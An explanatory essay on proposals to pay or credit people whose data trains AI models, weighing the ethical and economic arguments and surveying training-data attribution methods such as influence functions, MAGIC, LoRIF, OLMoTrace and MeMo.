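Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who works at Microsoft, argued in his 2013 book *Who Owns the Future?* that the value of large computer networks comes from ordinary people whom the networks' owners don't pay. In *Should we treat data as labor?*, Lanier and Weyl explain that the internet's creators imagined a place for the free exchange of ideas, and a few companies, which Lanier calls "siren servers", found ways to profit from what people gave away there. Each service becomes more useful as more people join it, so competitors struggle to draw users away. People supply data that trains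 the companies' algorithms when they tag a friend in a picture, tell a voice assistant to skip a song or review a barber.

In 2018 the economist Glen Weyl helped to turn this complaint into a proposal, in the book *Radical Markets* with the law professor Eric Posner and in a paper with Lanier and three others. The paper, *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018), argues that companies neglect users' part in creating data when they treat it as capital, and should treat it at least partly as labour. Lanier and Weyl hope this would give people an income and a new source of meaning if many traditional occupations disappear.

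"Data dignity" is a broader name for the same programme. *Prosocial Media* (Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) uses it to mean fair compensation, recognition and decent working conditions for people who produce data. Lanier applies it to large AI models, which he regards as a collaboration among everyone who supplied the data. TechCentral.ie reports his view that anyone who opened the "black box" would find only people, represented by the data they made and the work they did. According to UCTV's *Data Dignity and the Inversion of AI* (2023), he wants explanations of a model's results to focus on how much particular inputs influenced them.

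Lanier's proposal is similar to Zanzotto's tracing of data sources, but Lanier asks for less. In a 2023 essay quoted in byandell's *Jaron Lanier--There is no AI*, he proposes connecting digital material with the people "who want to be known for having made it", and only some versions of the idea include payment. Zanzotto wants companies to repay everyone who contributed, including people who don't know they did.

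Supporters of payment tend to mix up four reasons for it: people deserve pay for their work, nobody asked them, they had too little bargaining power to get good terms, and the supply of good data may suffer without pay. These reasons lead to different answers about who should get money.

### Did they do any work?

In *On cultural monopsonies and data-as-labor*, Posner imagines amateurs playing softball in a park while strangers watch from picnic blankets. By custom the players can't demand money, because they are only playing, yet a professional gets paid for the same activity. Posner suspects that such customs often benefit whoever would otherwise have to pay. Husbands long benefited from the idea that cooking, cleaning and raising children weren't work in the way their own jobs were. He thinks Facebook and Google now benefit from the idea that internet users are merely consumers.

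The comparison with housework shows that people can overlook real work, but it doesn't show that clicking is work. Housework takes hours, while someone who looks up a train time spends a few seconds on it, for her own purposes, and would have done the same if the search engine had kept no record. Jonker (2025), in *Is Data Labor?*, finds that our everyday idea of work emphasises importance and effort, and so doesn't generally favour counting data contributions as work. Tae Wan Kim, a business ethicist quoted by Carnegie Mellon University, says we are either "horses leaving digital manure behind" or essential workers. An abstract on The Living Library describes scrolling, clicking and solving reCAPTCHAs as a "thin form of labor", which falls between Kim's two options.

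The case for payment is much stronger for a published translation or a careful answer on a programming forum, which took skill and time. But much of this material was produced by people doing paid jobs. A telephone company, for example, pays its call-centre agents to deal with customers, and the transcripts are a by-product of that work. Few people think a furniture maker who sells offcuts owes the carpenter a share.

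The agent could answer that her wage paid only for the calls. Neither she nor the company was thinking about a chatbot when they agreed on it, and she would probably have asked for more if she had known that the transcripts might help to replace her. This reply is good for agents hired years ago, but weaker for those who take the job today knowing what the company does with transcripts, unless they have no real chance to negotiate.

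People also learn from each other's work, mostly without paying. A junior translator studies her seniors' published versions and later competes with them. Zanzotto replied in his 2018 Italian article that a company can copy a trained model without limit, which nobody could do with an apprentice. This difference explains why the company gains so much more and why the older translators may lose more customers, but not why the company would owe them for learning from their work when the junior translator doesn't. Scale may be a good reason for society to share out the gains, but society could do that without paying the particular people whose work the model learned from.

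Even where people deserve pay for their effort, HitAI wouldn't necessarily provide it, because it repays them for their influence on the machine's decisions. A translator might spend a month on a poem that never affects an answer, and an afternoon on a manual that the model uses every day. If she deserves pay for her effort, the poem should earn her more, but HitAI would pay her only for the manual.

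### What remains of the word "theft"?

Zanzotto calls the use of all this data an "enormous and legal knowledge theft". Theft is ordinarily a crime, so calling it "legal" weakens the accusation considerably. A company that copies a review also doesn't deprive the writer of it, as a thief would.

Economists call data nonrival because many firms can use the same person's location history or medical records at once. Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, point out that society may therefore gain when many firms do. Charging for something that nobody uses up can be wasteful. If a fee stops a clinic from using existing records to improve its diagnoses, its patients are worse off and the records are no safer or more plentiful.

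Jones and Tonetti nevertheless conclude that giving consumers property rights in their data can come close to the best possible outcome. Firms may hoard data for fear that a new rival will overtake them, while consumers would weigh their privacy against the money they could make by selling to many firms. In their column *Consumers should own their data*, they note that firms in the United States typically own consumers' data by default. They argue for changing this on grounds of efficiency, so their argument would hold even if the firms had done nothing wrong. It also does not require a fee for each decision, since a consumer could sell her data once to each buyer.

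The remaining complaint behind the word "theft" is that companies took something without asking. The guest who reviewed a hotel in 2015 let anyone read her review, but she can hardly have agreed to a use she had never heard of. The company may reply that she accepted the website's terms, but few people read those terms, and a guest who did couldn't have changed them.

Lack of consent is a reason to ask people first, but not necessarily to pay them. Paying afterwards wouldn't make up for failing to ask someone who would have refused at any price. Sometimes it isn't clear whom to ask. Vincent, Li and colleagues (2021) observe in *Data Leverage* that data with a social component often contains information about more than one person. One guest in a wedding photograph may want to sell the picture while another wants it deleted.

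Zanzotto also likens HitAI researchers to Robin Hood's Merry Men. The comparison fits his proposal badly because Robin Hood gave to the poor, while HitAI would pay whoever supplied useful knowledge. A surgeon whose notes helped train a model might receive far more than the person who cleans her operating theatre.

### What could one user demand?

Companies can answer that they already pay users for their data with free search, maps and email. Lanier and Weyl accept that this is an exchange in kind but doubt that it is the best one available. Posner compares users to traditional housewives, who got their keep but not what their contribution would have earned in a market.

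A free service also rewards only the people who use it. If a company copies reviews from somebody else's website, the reviewers may never have used any of its products.

Lanier and Weyl blame monopsony, a market in which one buyer, or a few, can hold the price down. In theory, a monopsonist also buys too little. Companies already collect a lot of data, so this makes more sense as a claim about quality. They may be getting too little carefully produced data.

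It is hard to say what a better market would pay. Posner's standard is the contributor's marginal product, the value that would disappear without her. Suppose a million people's data is worth €10 million a year to a platform, but losing any one person's data would cost it only a cent because the rest is so similar. Paying each person her marginal product would then cost €10,000 in total. A free map might be a generous price for one person's data, even though everyone's data together is very valuable. Posner's standard doesn't assign the other €9.99 million to any user. The platform keeps it because it can do without any one user more easily than that user can do without the platform.

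The comparison with labour is most useful for understanding bargaining. Jonker explains that labour regulation and policy focus on the bargaining workers face, and by that standard it doesn't matter whether clicking feels like work. A factory can usually spare one worker but not all of them at once, which is why workers bargain together. Lanier and Weyl propose "data labor unions", which could call strikes and certify the quality of their members' data. They suggest that regulators consider how a minimum data wage would work, given that people often enjoy this kind of work.

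More bargaining power for users wouldn't necessarily lead to payments. According to the abstract on The Living Library, the key issue is whether platforms use data on fair terms, not who owns it. Users with more power might prefer other terms to payment, such as a promise not to sell their data or an easy way to move their photographs to another service.

### Striking, poisoning and switching

Vincent and colleagues use the term "data leverage" for the power people have because technology depends on their data. A group exerts it by harming a company's technology, helping a competitor's, or threatening to do either.

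In a data strike, people withhold their data or delete it. They can leave a service, block its trackers, or keep using it but stop rating things. Deleting old data achieves little if the company keeps the models that learned from it, a practice that Vincent and colleagues call data laundering. Regulators can sometimes make companies delete the models too. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission forced a company to delete customers' photographs and the facial recognition models it had trained on them.

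Data poisoning means supplying data that makes a system worse. Somebody who dislikes pop music might leave it streaming in an empty room so that the service recommends pop to others who share her tastes. Skilled attackers need very little bad data. In one experiment that Vincent and colleagues cite, poisoning less than 1 per cent of the training set meaningfully changed a model's performance. If the company finds and removes the bad data, the attack has the same effect as a strike. Poisoning may be illegal, and it harms other users. It would be very hard to justify against a system that doctors rely on.

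The third method, "conscious data contribution", is to give data to a competitor. In 2015, for example, dissatisfied users of the discussion site Reddit moved to its rivals Voat and Snapzu.

A small group of users can usually do more by taking their data to a competitor than by withholding it, because a model gains less from each new example as its training set grows. Suppose a recommender's error rate falls by a tenth whenever its data doubles. A large platform has data from 100 million people and an error rate of 10 per cent. If a million users delete their data, the rate rises to about 10.02 per cent, too small a change to notice. If they take the data to a start-up with only 10,000 users, the start-up's error rate falls from about 41 to 20 per cent, which is still about twice the platform's. Vincent and colleagues add that a lack of capital, or the trouble of switching, may keep such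 a rival from competing effectively.

Mass participation would change these figures, and there is some support for it. In a survey that Vincent and colleagues cite, half of the respondents were interested in changing how they used a company's technology as a protest, and 30 per cent were already doing so. But this interest may not lead people to withdraw much data. In another study they cite, only a minority of people who deleted the dating app Grindr tried to close their accounts or remove their personal data. Strikers are also the first to suffer, because a service with less data about them gives them worse recommendations.

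Data leverage works best for people who still have data to withhold. Call-centre agents might resist while the company needs more of their transcripts, but once it has enough transcripts and dismisses the agents, they have no more data to withhold.

### Will good data keep coming?

The remaining argument for payment is practical. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues argue that neglecting users' role reduces their incentives, and Posner expects big companies would get better data if they paid people for specific contributions. AI could make the problem worse. If a chatbot answers questions that programmers used to post on a public forum, fewer people may write answers that a later model could learn from.

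Companies already pay for some data, as when they hire people to label photographs. A sceptic might argue that they would buy more if better data were worth the price. Posner thinks companies hide these payments and very likely avoid wider ones to protect a custom that benefits them, but he offers no evidence of that motive. Payment can also attract bad data. If a website paid for every hotel review, people who had never stayed at the hotel would submit reviews, so somebody would have to check them.

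If payment is meant as an incentive, it matters mainly for data that people have yet to produce. Paying a retired radiologist for scans she read ten years ago can't improve those reports, though it might persuade younger colleagues that careful reports will earn them money later. Incentives are a reason to pay for data that is scarce and hard to produce, but not for another click of a kind the company already has by the billion.

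Therefore, none of the four grounds justifies paying everyone for every decision. Zanzotto also argues that people will need the money because AI will take their jobs.

### Are the jobs disappearing?

In 2019 Zanzotto relied on a McKinsey Global Institute report that he called pessimistic. By his account, it included a forecast that AI might replace activities equivalent to those of 1.1 billion employees and erase $15.8 trillion in wages. But replacing activities doesn't necessarily eliminate jobs. If software takes over a fifth of each of five accountants' work, it has replaced the equivalent of one accountant, but the firm may keep all five and take on more clients.

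The strongest sign of harm in the 2025 studies concerned young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They first reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones, after allowing for shocks that affected whole firms. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown.

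Other studies from that year found no general effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked data on chatbot use by Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records, and found no significant change in earnings or hours. Their estimates ruled out average effects of more than a couple of per cent. The Budget Lab at Yale found no discernible disruption of the American labour market in the 33 months after ChatGPT appeared.

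These results can all be true, because employers can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone, and beginners are too few to move a national average much. The studies cover only the first few years, when many firms were still working out how to use the technology. They show no sign that the mass unemployment Zanzotto feared had begun, but they don't rule it out.

Few young people have had time to produce much professional data, so if they do lose work first, repayment would do the least for the group with the clearest evidence of harm.

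### Whom would each scheme miss?

Governments could share the gains from AI without tracing anyone's data. A universal basic income would pay every resident a regular sum whether or not they worked. A tax on profits could fund retraining and benefits for people who lose their jobs. Or the state could hold shares in AI companies and pay out the dividends, much as Alaska pays its residents from a fund built on oil revenue.

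The table shows who would get money, assuming that each government pays only its own residents.

| | Credit for data | Basic income | Tax-funded help for people who lose work | Dividends from public shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retired translator whose texts train a model | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Beginner who can't find a first job | Little or nothing | Yes | Only if the rules cover people who have never had a job | Yes |
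| Taxi driver replaced by driverless cars | Only if the cars learned from her driving | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Worker abroad who labelled the training data | Yes, if the trace reaches her | No | No | No |

Zanzotto rejects basic income because governments would have to fund it through national taxes, while companies operate across borders and pay tax wherever it suits them. This difficulty is real, but it also applies to HitAI. A company that can move its profits to avoid tax can probably move them to avoid a repayment law, and Zanzotto expects that extending copyright internationally would be very slow. He adds that grants for HitAI would need only a small fraction of the resources that a basic income requires, but this compares the cost of starting HitAI with the cost of running a basic income.

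A basic income has its own drawbacks. It spreads money so widely that the taxi driver might get far less than she used to earn, and it gives users no more power to negotiate with platforms. Vi Hart, a researcher at Microsoft who once favoured a basic income, came to fear that it could do more harm than good within the existing system. Scott Santens, the editor who introduced Hart's *Changing my Mind about AI, Universal Basic Income*, disagreed about this but praised what Hart wrote on the value of human data and the hidden labour behind AI.

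Public shareholding is the most direct response to Zanzotto's complaint that only the few who own shares in these companies profit from the machines. It would make everyone a shareholder, with no need to establish whose transcript contributed to which answer. But the dividends would depend on the companies' success, and a government that profits from AI companies might be reluctant to regulate them strictly.

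These schemes suit people who need an income better than credit for data does. Credit is better for contributors in other countries, whom a national scheme would leave out, and for anyone who wants recognition for what they made. A government could tax AI profits to support people who lose work and also require companies to credit the contributors they can identify.

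## Can a decision be traced to the data behind it?

A company can credit only the contributors it can identify. Zanzotto gave support vector machines and decision trees as examples of models that already made identifying contributors possible, but described doing so for neural networks as "a research topic".

### Support vectors and leaves

A support vector machine sorts new cases into two classes by comparing them with examples from its training data. Its score for a new case *x* is

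f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b

Each *xᵢ* is a training example, and *yᵢ* is its label, +1 for one class and −1 for the other. *K* measures how similar the example is to the new case, *αᵢ* is the weight that training assigns to the example, and *b* is a constant. Σ means that the products are added up over all the examples. If the score is above zero, the new case goes into the +1 class. Training usually gives many examples a weight of zero, so they don't affect the score. The remaining examples are called support vectors.

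Suppose a bank uses such a machine to decide on loans, labelling past customers +1 if they repaid and −1 if they defaulted. The constant *b* is 0 and there are three support vectors. Anna repaid her loan, and her record has a weight of 0.75 and a similarity of 0.8 to the new applicant's, so it contributes +0.6. Ben also repaid, and his record contributes +0.3. Carla defaulted, and hers contributes −0.2. The total is +0.7, so the bank approves the loan.

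The bank can therefore list whose records took part in the decision and how much each one counted, as Zanzotto says. But it is still unclear whether Carla should get credit, because the machine used her record, but the record counted against the loan that made the profit. If the bank credits only the records that favoured the loan, Anna gets two thirds of the credit and Ben one third. If it credits every record by the size of its contribution, regardless of direction, Carla gets 18 per cent.

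These contributions also differ from the effect of removing someone's data. Subtracting Anna's contribution from the score leaves 0.1, but the bank might get a different score if it retrained the machine without her record, because training would choose new weights for everyone else. Another customer with almost the same history, whose weight had been zero, might receive a weight similar to Anna's, and the score would hardly change. Removing Carla's record could have a much larger effect, even though it lowered this applicant's score only slightly. If she is the only defaulter in the data, a machine trained without her has no example of a bad loan and will approve everybody, which makes its scores worthless.

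A decision tree applies a series of tests to a case and ends at a leaf, which gives the answer. A bank's tree might test whether an applicant's debts exceed half her income, and then whether she has been in her job for less than a year. If both are true, she reaches a leaf containing 40 past customers, 30 of whom defaulted. The tree estimates her risk of default at 75 per cent, and the bank refuses her application.

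Those 40 records justify the decision in Zanzotto's sense, and each counts equally. Together they decided the outcome, but removing any one of them would not change it. If the bank removed one of the defaulters, for example, the leaf would hold 29 defaults among 39 customers, or 74 per cent, and the bank would still refuse. The list of 40 also omits customers whose records helped to shape the questions. The training procedure chose "half her income" as the dividing line by comparing all the bank's records, including thousands that are in other leaves. Removing some of those could move the line and send the applicant to a leaf with a different answer.

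For some simple models, statisticians can accurately estimate the effect of removing training data with little computation. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, explain that this works for models such as linear and logistic regression because their training problem is convex, which roughly means it is shaped like a single bowl. Banks often use logistic regression for credit scoring, so a bank could estimate fairly accurately how a score depended on particular groups of past customers. Zanzotto was right that some models are traceable, but tracing them takes more than a list of weights or a decision-tree leaf.

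### What an influence function measures

Training a neural network leaves behind only its parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and not a list of the examples used. Each example may have changed a great many of these parameters. Training the network again without one example is the direct way to find out what that example did, but testing a million examples this way would take a million more training runs.

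Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted it to neural networks in 2017. The usual formula is

−∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(train)

The hospital's scan reader gave the emergency doctor the answer "no bleed" for a man's scan. "Test" is that scan and answer, and "train" is an old scan and its report. *L* is the loss, a number that gets smaller as the network assigns the given answer a higher probability.

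∇L(train) is the gradient of the loss on the old scan. For each parameter, it gives the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. Training moves the parameters against the gradient to reduce the loss, which is why the formula begins with a minus sign.

*H*, the Hessian, describes how the average loss over all the training data curves as the parameters change. In directions where the loss rises steeply, the other examples keep the parameters from moving far, but where the loss is almost flat, a small push moves them a long way. Multiplying the old scan's push by the inverse, H⁻¹, gives the movement it would cause.

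The gradient ∇L(test) then converts this movement into a change in the loss on the man's scan. The raised T means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the products.

In a network with a single parameter, the gradients might be 2 for the man's scan and 3 for the old one, with a Hessian of 6. The influence is −2 × ⅙ × 3 = −1. The negative result means giving the old scan more weight would lower the loss on "no bleed", so the old scan pushed the network towards its wrong answer. If there were 1,000 training scans, removing this one would raise the loss by about 0.001. The network would then give "no bleed" a slightly lower probability, but its answer would almost certainly stay the same.

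Some researchers drop the minus sign to measure the effect of taking weight away from an example, so supporting examples get positive scores. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) do this in *Under the Influence* and also list reasons to distrust the formula for neural networks. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Engineers rarely train a network that far, and its loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. The standard fixes make the formula usable but change what it estimates, so the result may no longer be the effect of removing the example.

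Model size is a further obstacle. The Hessian of a network with a billion parameters has a billion times a billion entries, and nobody can invert it exactly, so every method for large models uses an approximation.

Chance also affects training. If engineers train a network twice on the same data but change the starting values or the order of the data, they get two somewhat different networks. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that nobody can attribute this variation to the data, because the data were the same both times.

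### Checking the estimates by retraining

Researchers can test an attribution method by removing a random part of the training data, retraining the model, and measuring how the loss on a particular answer changes. They repeat this for many random subsets and check how well the method predicts the order of the results. The usual score is a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and about 0 for random guessing.

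MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's method, did far better on this test than its predecessors. It works backwards through every step of training to calculate how each example's weight affected the final result, instead of approximating the Hessian. The starting values and the order of the data stay fixed, so the training is repeatable. When they removed a random 1 per cent of the data from a small image classifier, MAGIC's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the real results, compared with 0.25 for the best existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, the correlation was 0.97, while the existing methods did no better than guessing.

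The Gemma result covers only fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. The predictions also got worse as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more of the data, up to 20 per cent. Explaining each answer takes three to five times as much computing as training the model. Training the image classifier took only 15 minutes on one processor, but a telephone company whose chatbot held a million conversations a day would need the computing power of several million trainings daily. A court might order such a calculation for one disputed answer if the model was small, but it would be far too expensive to run for a half-cent payment to a call-centre agent.

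In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) then tried MAGIC on small language models that learned arithmetic from scratch. They trained the models on a mixture of web text and four types of arithmetic material, and tested them on combinations of operations missing from the training data. When they applied MAGIC to the full training run of an 86-million-parameter model, the calculation overflowed and 45 per cent of the scores were not finite numbers. Limiting the size of the intermediate values fixed the overflow, but the scores then correlated with the results of retraining at only 0.17 and 0.22, statistically indistinguishable from chance.

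The method worked over short stretches of training, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.99 for 100 steps of a 152-million-parameter model. But someone whose text appeared only outside those 100 steps would get no score.

A more serious problem for paying individuals is that the scores for single blocks of text held only for the training run that produced them. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks in runs with a different random seed, batch size or training algorithm, the new rankings were almost unrelated to the old ones, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. So if the telephone company retrained its chatbot on the same transcripts, an agent near the top of the list might drop to the middle even though her work hadn't changed.

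The company could average the scores over many training runs, which Ilyas and Engstrom suggest for learning how a training procedure behaves on average. But this would multiply the cost and describe the typical chatbot the procedure produces, not the one that spoke to the customer.

### Can the methods handle a large model?

*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) greatly reduces the computing resources needed for attribution by compressing the gradients. The method calculates each training example's gradient once, stores it in compact form, and compares it with the gradient of each new answer. The paper demonstrates this on Apertus-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model, with 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. The most accurate version needed about 1,335 gibibytes of storage, which fits on a few ordinary disks, and compared 1,000 answers with all the stored gradients in 844 seconds. At less than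 a second per answer, query time would no longer rule out per-decision repayment, at least for fine-tuning data.

Checking whether the scores are right is harder, because retraining a model this large many times takes too much computing. Li and colleagues instead gave the model one more training step on the top-ranked examples and checked whether its answer became more likely. By this measure their method scored 0.39 per cent, about twice the 0.18 per cent of its main competitor. They also had another language model rate how relevant the top example was to each answer on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 2.9.

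They did retrain a much smaller model, GPT-2 small, after removing single examples from a set of 1,024. The table compares that test with the others.

| Test | Parameters | What the researchers removed | Correlation with the measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and Engstrom, fine-tuning | 2 billion | Random 1 per cent of the data | 0.97 |
| Lee and colleagues, 100 steps of training | 152 million | Random groups of text blocks | 0.86–0.99 |
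| Lee and colleagues, whole training | 86 million | Random groups of text blocks | 0.17–0.22 |
| Li and colleagues, Wikipedia text | 124 million | Random groups of examples | 0.34 |
| Li and colleagues, 1,024 examples | 124 million | Single examples | 0.40 |
| Li and colleagues, fine-tuning | 70 billion | Nothing | Not measured |

A correlation of 0.40 is useful to an engineer looking for bad training data, who can inspect the top few examples and ignore the false leads. It is much less useful for deciding whom to pay, because a false lead sends money to the wrong person.

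Fine-tuning data is also only a small part of what a language model learns from. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports about 3.2 billion documents in the training data of OLMo-2-32B, an openly documented language model, and only 1.7 million of them belong to the last stage of training. If LoRIF's storage grew in proportion, 3.2 billion documents would need roughly 1.1 million gibibytes, and a search for 1,000 answers would take about eight days on the same equipment. A large company could probably afford the disks and shorten the search with more machines. But it would also have to calculate a gradient for every document, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested their method's accuracy at that scale.

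### Do the top-ranked examples contain the answer?

An attribution method might give a high score to the text from which a model learned a fact, or to text that merely resembles the question. Sindlinger and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish the two. They trained GPT-2-type models on a collection of text, then trained them again without the sentences related to a particular grammatical pattern or fact. If a model learned the pattern or fact only when those sentences were included, they were presumably responsible, and a good attribution method should rank them highly.

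The results depended heavily on what the model had learned. Up to 86 per cent of the ten highest-ranked examples contained the pattern for sentences such as "There are few cars", but at most 30 per cent did for sentences such as "The boy hurt himself". A simple word search got a perfect result on the second type because it could look for the word "himself".

Facts were also difficult to trace. A sentence counted as a hit if it mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France for the capital of France. At most 35 per cent of the top ten sentences were hits in one collection, and at most 26 per cent in another, drawn from Wikipedia. With one of the methods, two thirds of the top sentences in the Wikipedia test mentioned only one part of the fact. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which probably ranked highly because an adjustment in the calculation favours short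 texts. If companies paid people by these scores, whoever wrote that fragment might earn more than someone who wrote an encyclopedia entry on Argentina.

A miss is not always a mistake, however, because a model can learn a good deal about Paris from sentences that never mention France. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on the Wikipedia facts only from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent, so the training data often contained other evidence for the right answer. The person who states a fact most clearly may not have contributed most to the model's answer. This makes it hard to define a correct attribution, and Sindlinger and colleagues warn that wrong ones could lead to unfair compensation.

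### Matching words and citing documents

Text matching searches the training data for the same words as the answer, without using gradients. OLMoTrace, which Liu and colleagues built, does this for OLMo models in about 4.5 seconds per answer. It indexes the training data in alphabetical order, so it can find the longest exact match starting at each word of the answer without reading all the data. It keeps long matches made up of unusual words, fetches up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by how closely their topic fits the conversation.

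OLMoTrace is good at showing that an apparently original phrase is not original. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a model wrote a Tolkien-style story containing the words "I'm going on an adventure", and OLMoTrace found them in a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. A payment based on that match would go to the fan, not to Tolkien's estate. If a phrase occurs in more than ten documents, the system picks ten at random, which is reasonable for an on-screen display but would make payment depend on chance.

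Liu and colleagues say that the documents aren't necessarily causes of the answer, and that nobody should treat them as citations supporting it. The model might have written the same sentence even if one of those documents had never existed. Its answer might also depend heavily on a document whose words it doesn't repeat. For example, a chatbot may settle a billing complaint as an experienced agent would have done without repeating any unusual phrase from her transcripts.

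Small changes can hide even direct copying. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code in which some names had been changed. For excerpts of more than 15 tokens (words or parts of words), OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than a competing method on a measure of how high the true source ranked in the results. Each changed name breaks a long match into short ones that many documents share.

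Matching also does little to trace decisions, as opposed to wording. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to an OLMo model's moral judgements. Of the words that matched the training data, 86 per cent were in the model's reasoning, 12 per cent in its explanation and only about 1 per cent in the decision. The decision was presumably much shorter than the reasoning, which would explain part of the difference. Still, a bank's one-word answer, "refuse", would match too many documents to show whose data was behind it.

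Chatbot citations usually come from documents retrieved for the question, rather than from tracing the answer back to training data. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, distinguish data that shaped a model's parameters during training from data that someone supplies with the question. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system searches for relevant documents and gives them to the model before it answers, so the company knows which documents the model received and can link to them.

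This record reliably shows which documents the model received, but the model may have ignored one of them or cited one that doesn't support the answer. The company can test whether a document affected the answer by asking the same question several times with and without it and comparing the answers. This is much easier than testing the effect of training data because it requires no retraining.

A newspaper might reasonably ask for credit whenever one of its articles changes a chatbot's answer. But that would give nothing to the people Zanzotto had in mind, whose writing trained the chatbot to read the article.

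### MeMo, a model made of sums

Zanzotto and colleagues have also tried to design a language model, MeMo, that is easier to trace. MeMo stores text directly instead of repeatedly adjusting parameters until it predicts the text well. Each token gets its own random vector, which is a long list of numbers. Multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products gives a result close to 0 if they belong to different tokens and about 1 if they belong to the same token.

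To store a passage, MeMo combines the vectors of a short sequence of words into one vector, *s*, and pairs it with *y*, the vector of the word that comes next. It multiplies every entry of *s* by every entry of *y*, which gives a table of numbers written s yᵀ. The memory, *C*, is the sum of all these tables:

C = s₁y₁ᵀ + s₂y₂ᵀ + s₃y₃ᵀ + …

To find the next word, MeMo multiplies the vector of the current sequence by *C*. If the sequence is the one stored as s₁, the first product gives about 1 × y₁ and the others give about 0, so the result is close to y₁, the correct next word. In Zanzotto and colleagues' example, "in the mathematics and" leads to "physics". For the input "in the mathematics or", three of the four words still match, and "physics" comes out with a weight of 0.75.

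Subtracting s₁y₁ᵀ from *C* makes MeMo forget a passage by removing the link between that sequence and its next word, without changing the other products. This is an advantage over the support vector machine, which needs new weights after every removal. In MeMo's simplest version, removing a stored passage changes a result by the amount that passage contributed.

Zanzotto and colleagues tested how much this kind of memory can hold, using random sequences instead of real language. With one layer, the number of sequences it could store grew in proportion to the number of parameters, regardless of sequence length. They then stacked several layers to handle longer passages, and made the task harder by inserting repeated phrases that had a different continuation each time. With 20 of these phrases, two layers were enough to store 250,000 sequences with an accuracy above 0.96. With 40, the model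 needed three layers to stay above 0.88.

These tests show that MeMo can memorise, but not that it can write a sensible letter or answer a question. Zanzotto and colleagues reported no standard language-model benchmarks because MeMo's software didn't work with the usual evaluation tools. They regard this as limiting comparisons with current models, not MeMo's capacity to memorise. The missing benchmarks matter more for credit, because people will pay for a model's answers only if they are good.

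The 2025 design also stores no owner labels. Each entry contains only a sequence and its next word. If two call-centre agents used the same phrase, the memory adds the same product twice, and nothing in it distinguishes one agent's copy from the other's. To subtract the transcripts of an agent who wanted to withdraw, the company would need a separate record of which ones were hers.

A memory of this kind could include labels. *TANSAR* (2026) describes one that keeps an identifier for every stored association in a register next to the matrix. The output is then a sum of contributions that someone can look up one by one. A company could link those identifiers to people if it knew who they were when it stored the data.

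*Towards Version-aware Operations and Transaction Memories for Multi-layer MeMo* (Li, 2026), written for a June 2026 workshop in Rome, follows up on MeMo by proposing two extra memories to record changes to the model. If an editor replaced "Pluto is a planet" with "Pluto is a dwarf planet", a trace command would lead from the new answer to the edit and the old value, and a rollback command would undo the edit. Li does not extend this tracing to data owners, and mentions linking edits to authors and sources only as a possible future use. The paper sets out how researchers could evaluate the system but reports no experiments.

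Li also recommends keeping an exact log of the edits wherever safety is critical. A log of this sort, kept from the day the data arrived, could solve the labelling problem in MeMo without new mathematics. But like Zanzotto's ownership-aware file system, it would be only as reliable as the names entered in it.

### Copying, groups and single shares

A company with searchable training data can support a claim about copying. When a long and unusual passage in an answer also appears in exactly one training document, the model very probably copied it from that document. Outsiders can check such a claim for OLMo, but not for most commercial models. Wührl and colleagues note that commercial services don't disclose their training data, and describe attribution for language models as still largely unsolved.

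A company can also test the effect of a whole group of data by removing it and training again. Lee and colleagues did this with their arithmetic models, restarting from a point at which the skill was just appearing. Without the worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of material at random. Removing basic arithmetic facts reduced the score to 126, while removing the same arithmetic written as computer code made little difference. The patterns for whole groups of data were similar across training runs, unlike the rankings of single blocks.

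The comparison with random removal is essential because almost any model gets worse with less data, but it can still be misleading. The model did better without web text partly because arithmetic made up a larger share of the remaining data. The worked examples also had an advantage because they were in the same format as the test.

For a large model, each such comparison requires another expensive training run. A company might do this for all its call-centre transcripts or for one publisher's archive, but not for each of ten thousand agents. It could use a small model instead and assume that the large one would behave similarly, though nobody has established that it would. Either way, the company would learn how much the transcripts improved the chatbot in general, but nothing about a particular agent or complaint.

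Wührl and colleagues point out that payment through a blanket licence, which covers a whole body of work for one fee, doesn't necessarily require anyone to trace individual answers. Recognition does require tracing, because a writer can't build a reputation as an expert if readers never learn which ideas were hers.

Repaying people for each decision requires the most demanding claim, that one person's data accounted for a specific share of a specific answer. No test so far supports that claim for a large neural network. Even in small models, estimates of a single example's influence are too imprecise, and they can change completely when engineers retrain the model. Rules for dividing money, such as the Shapley value, don't remove this difficulty, because applying them also requires knowing how the result changes when someone's data is missing.

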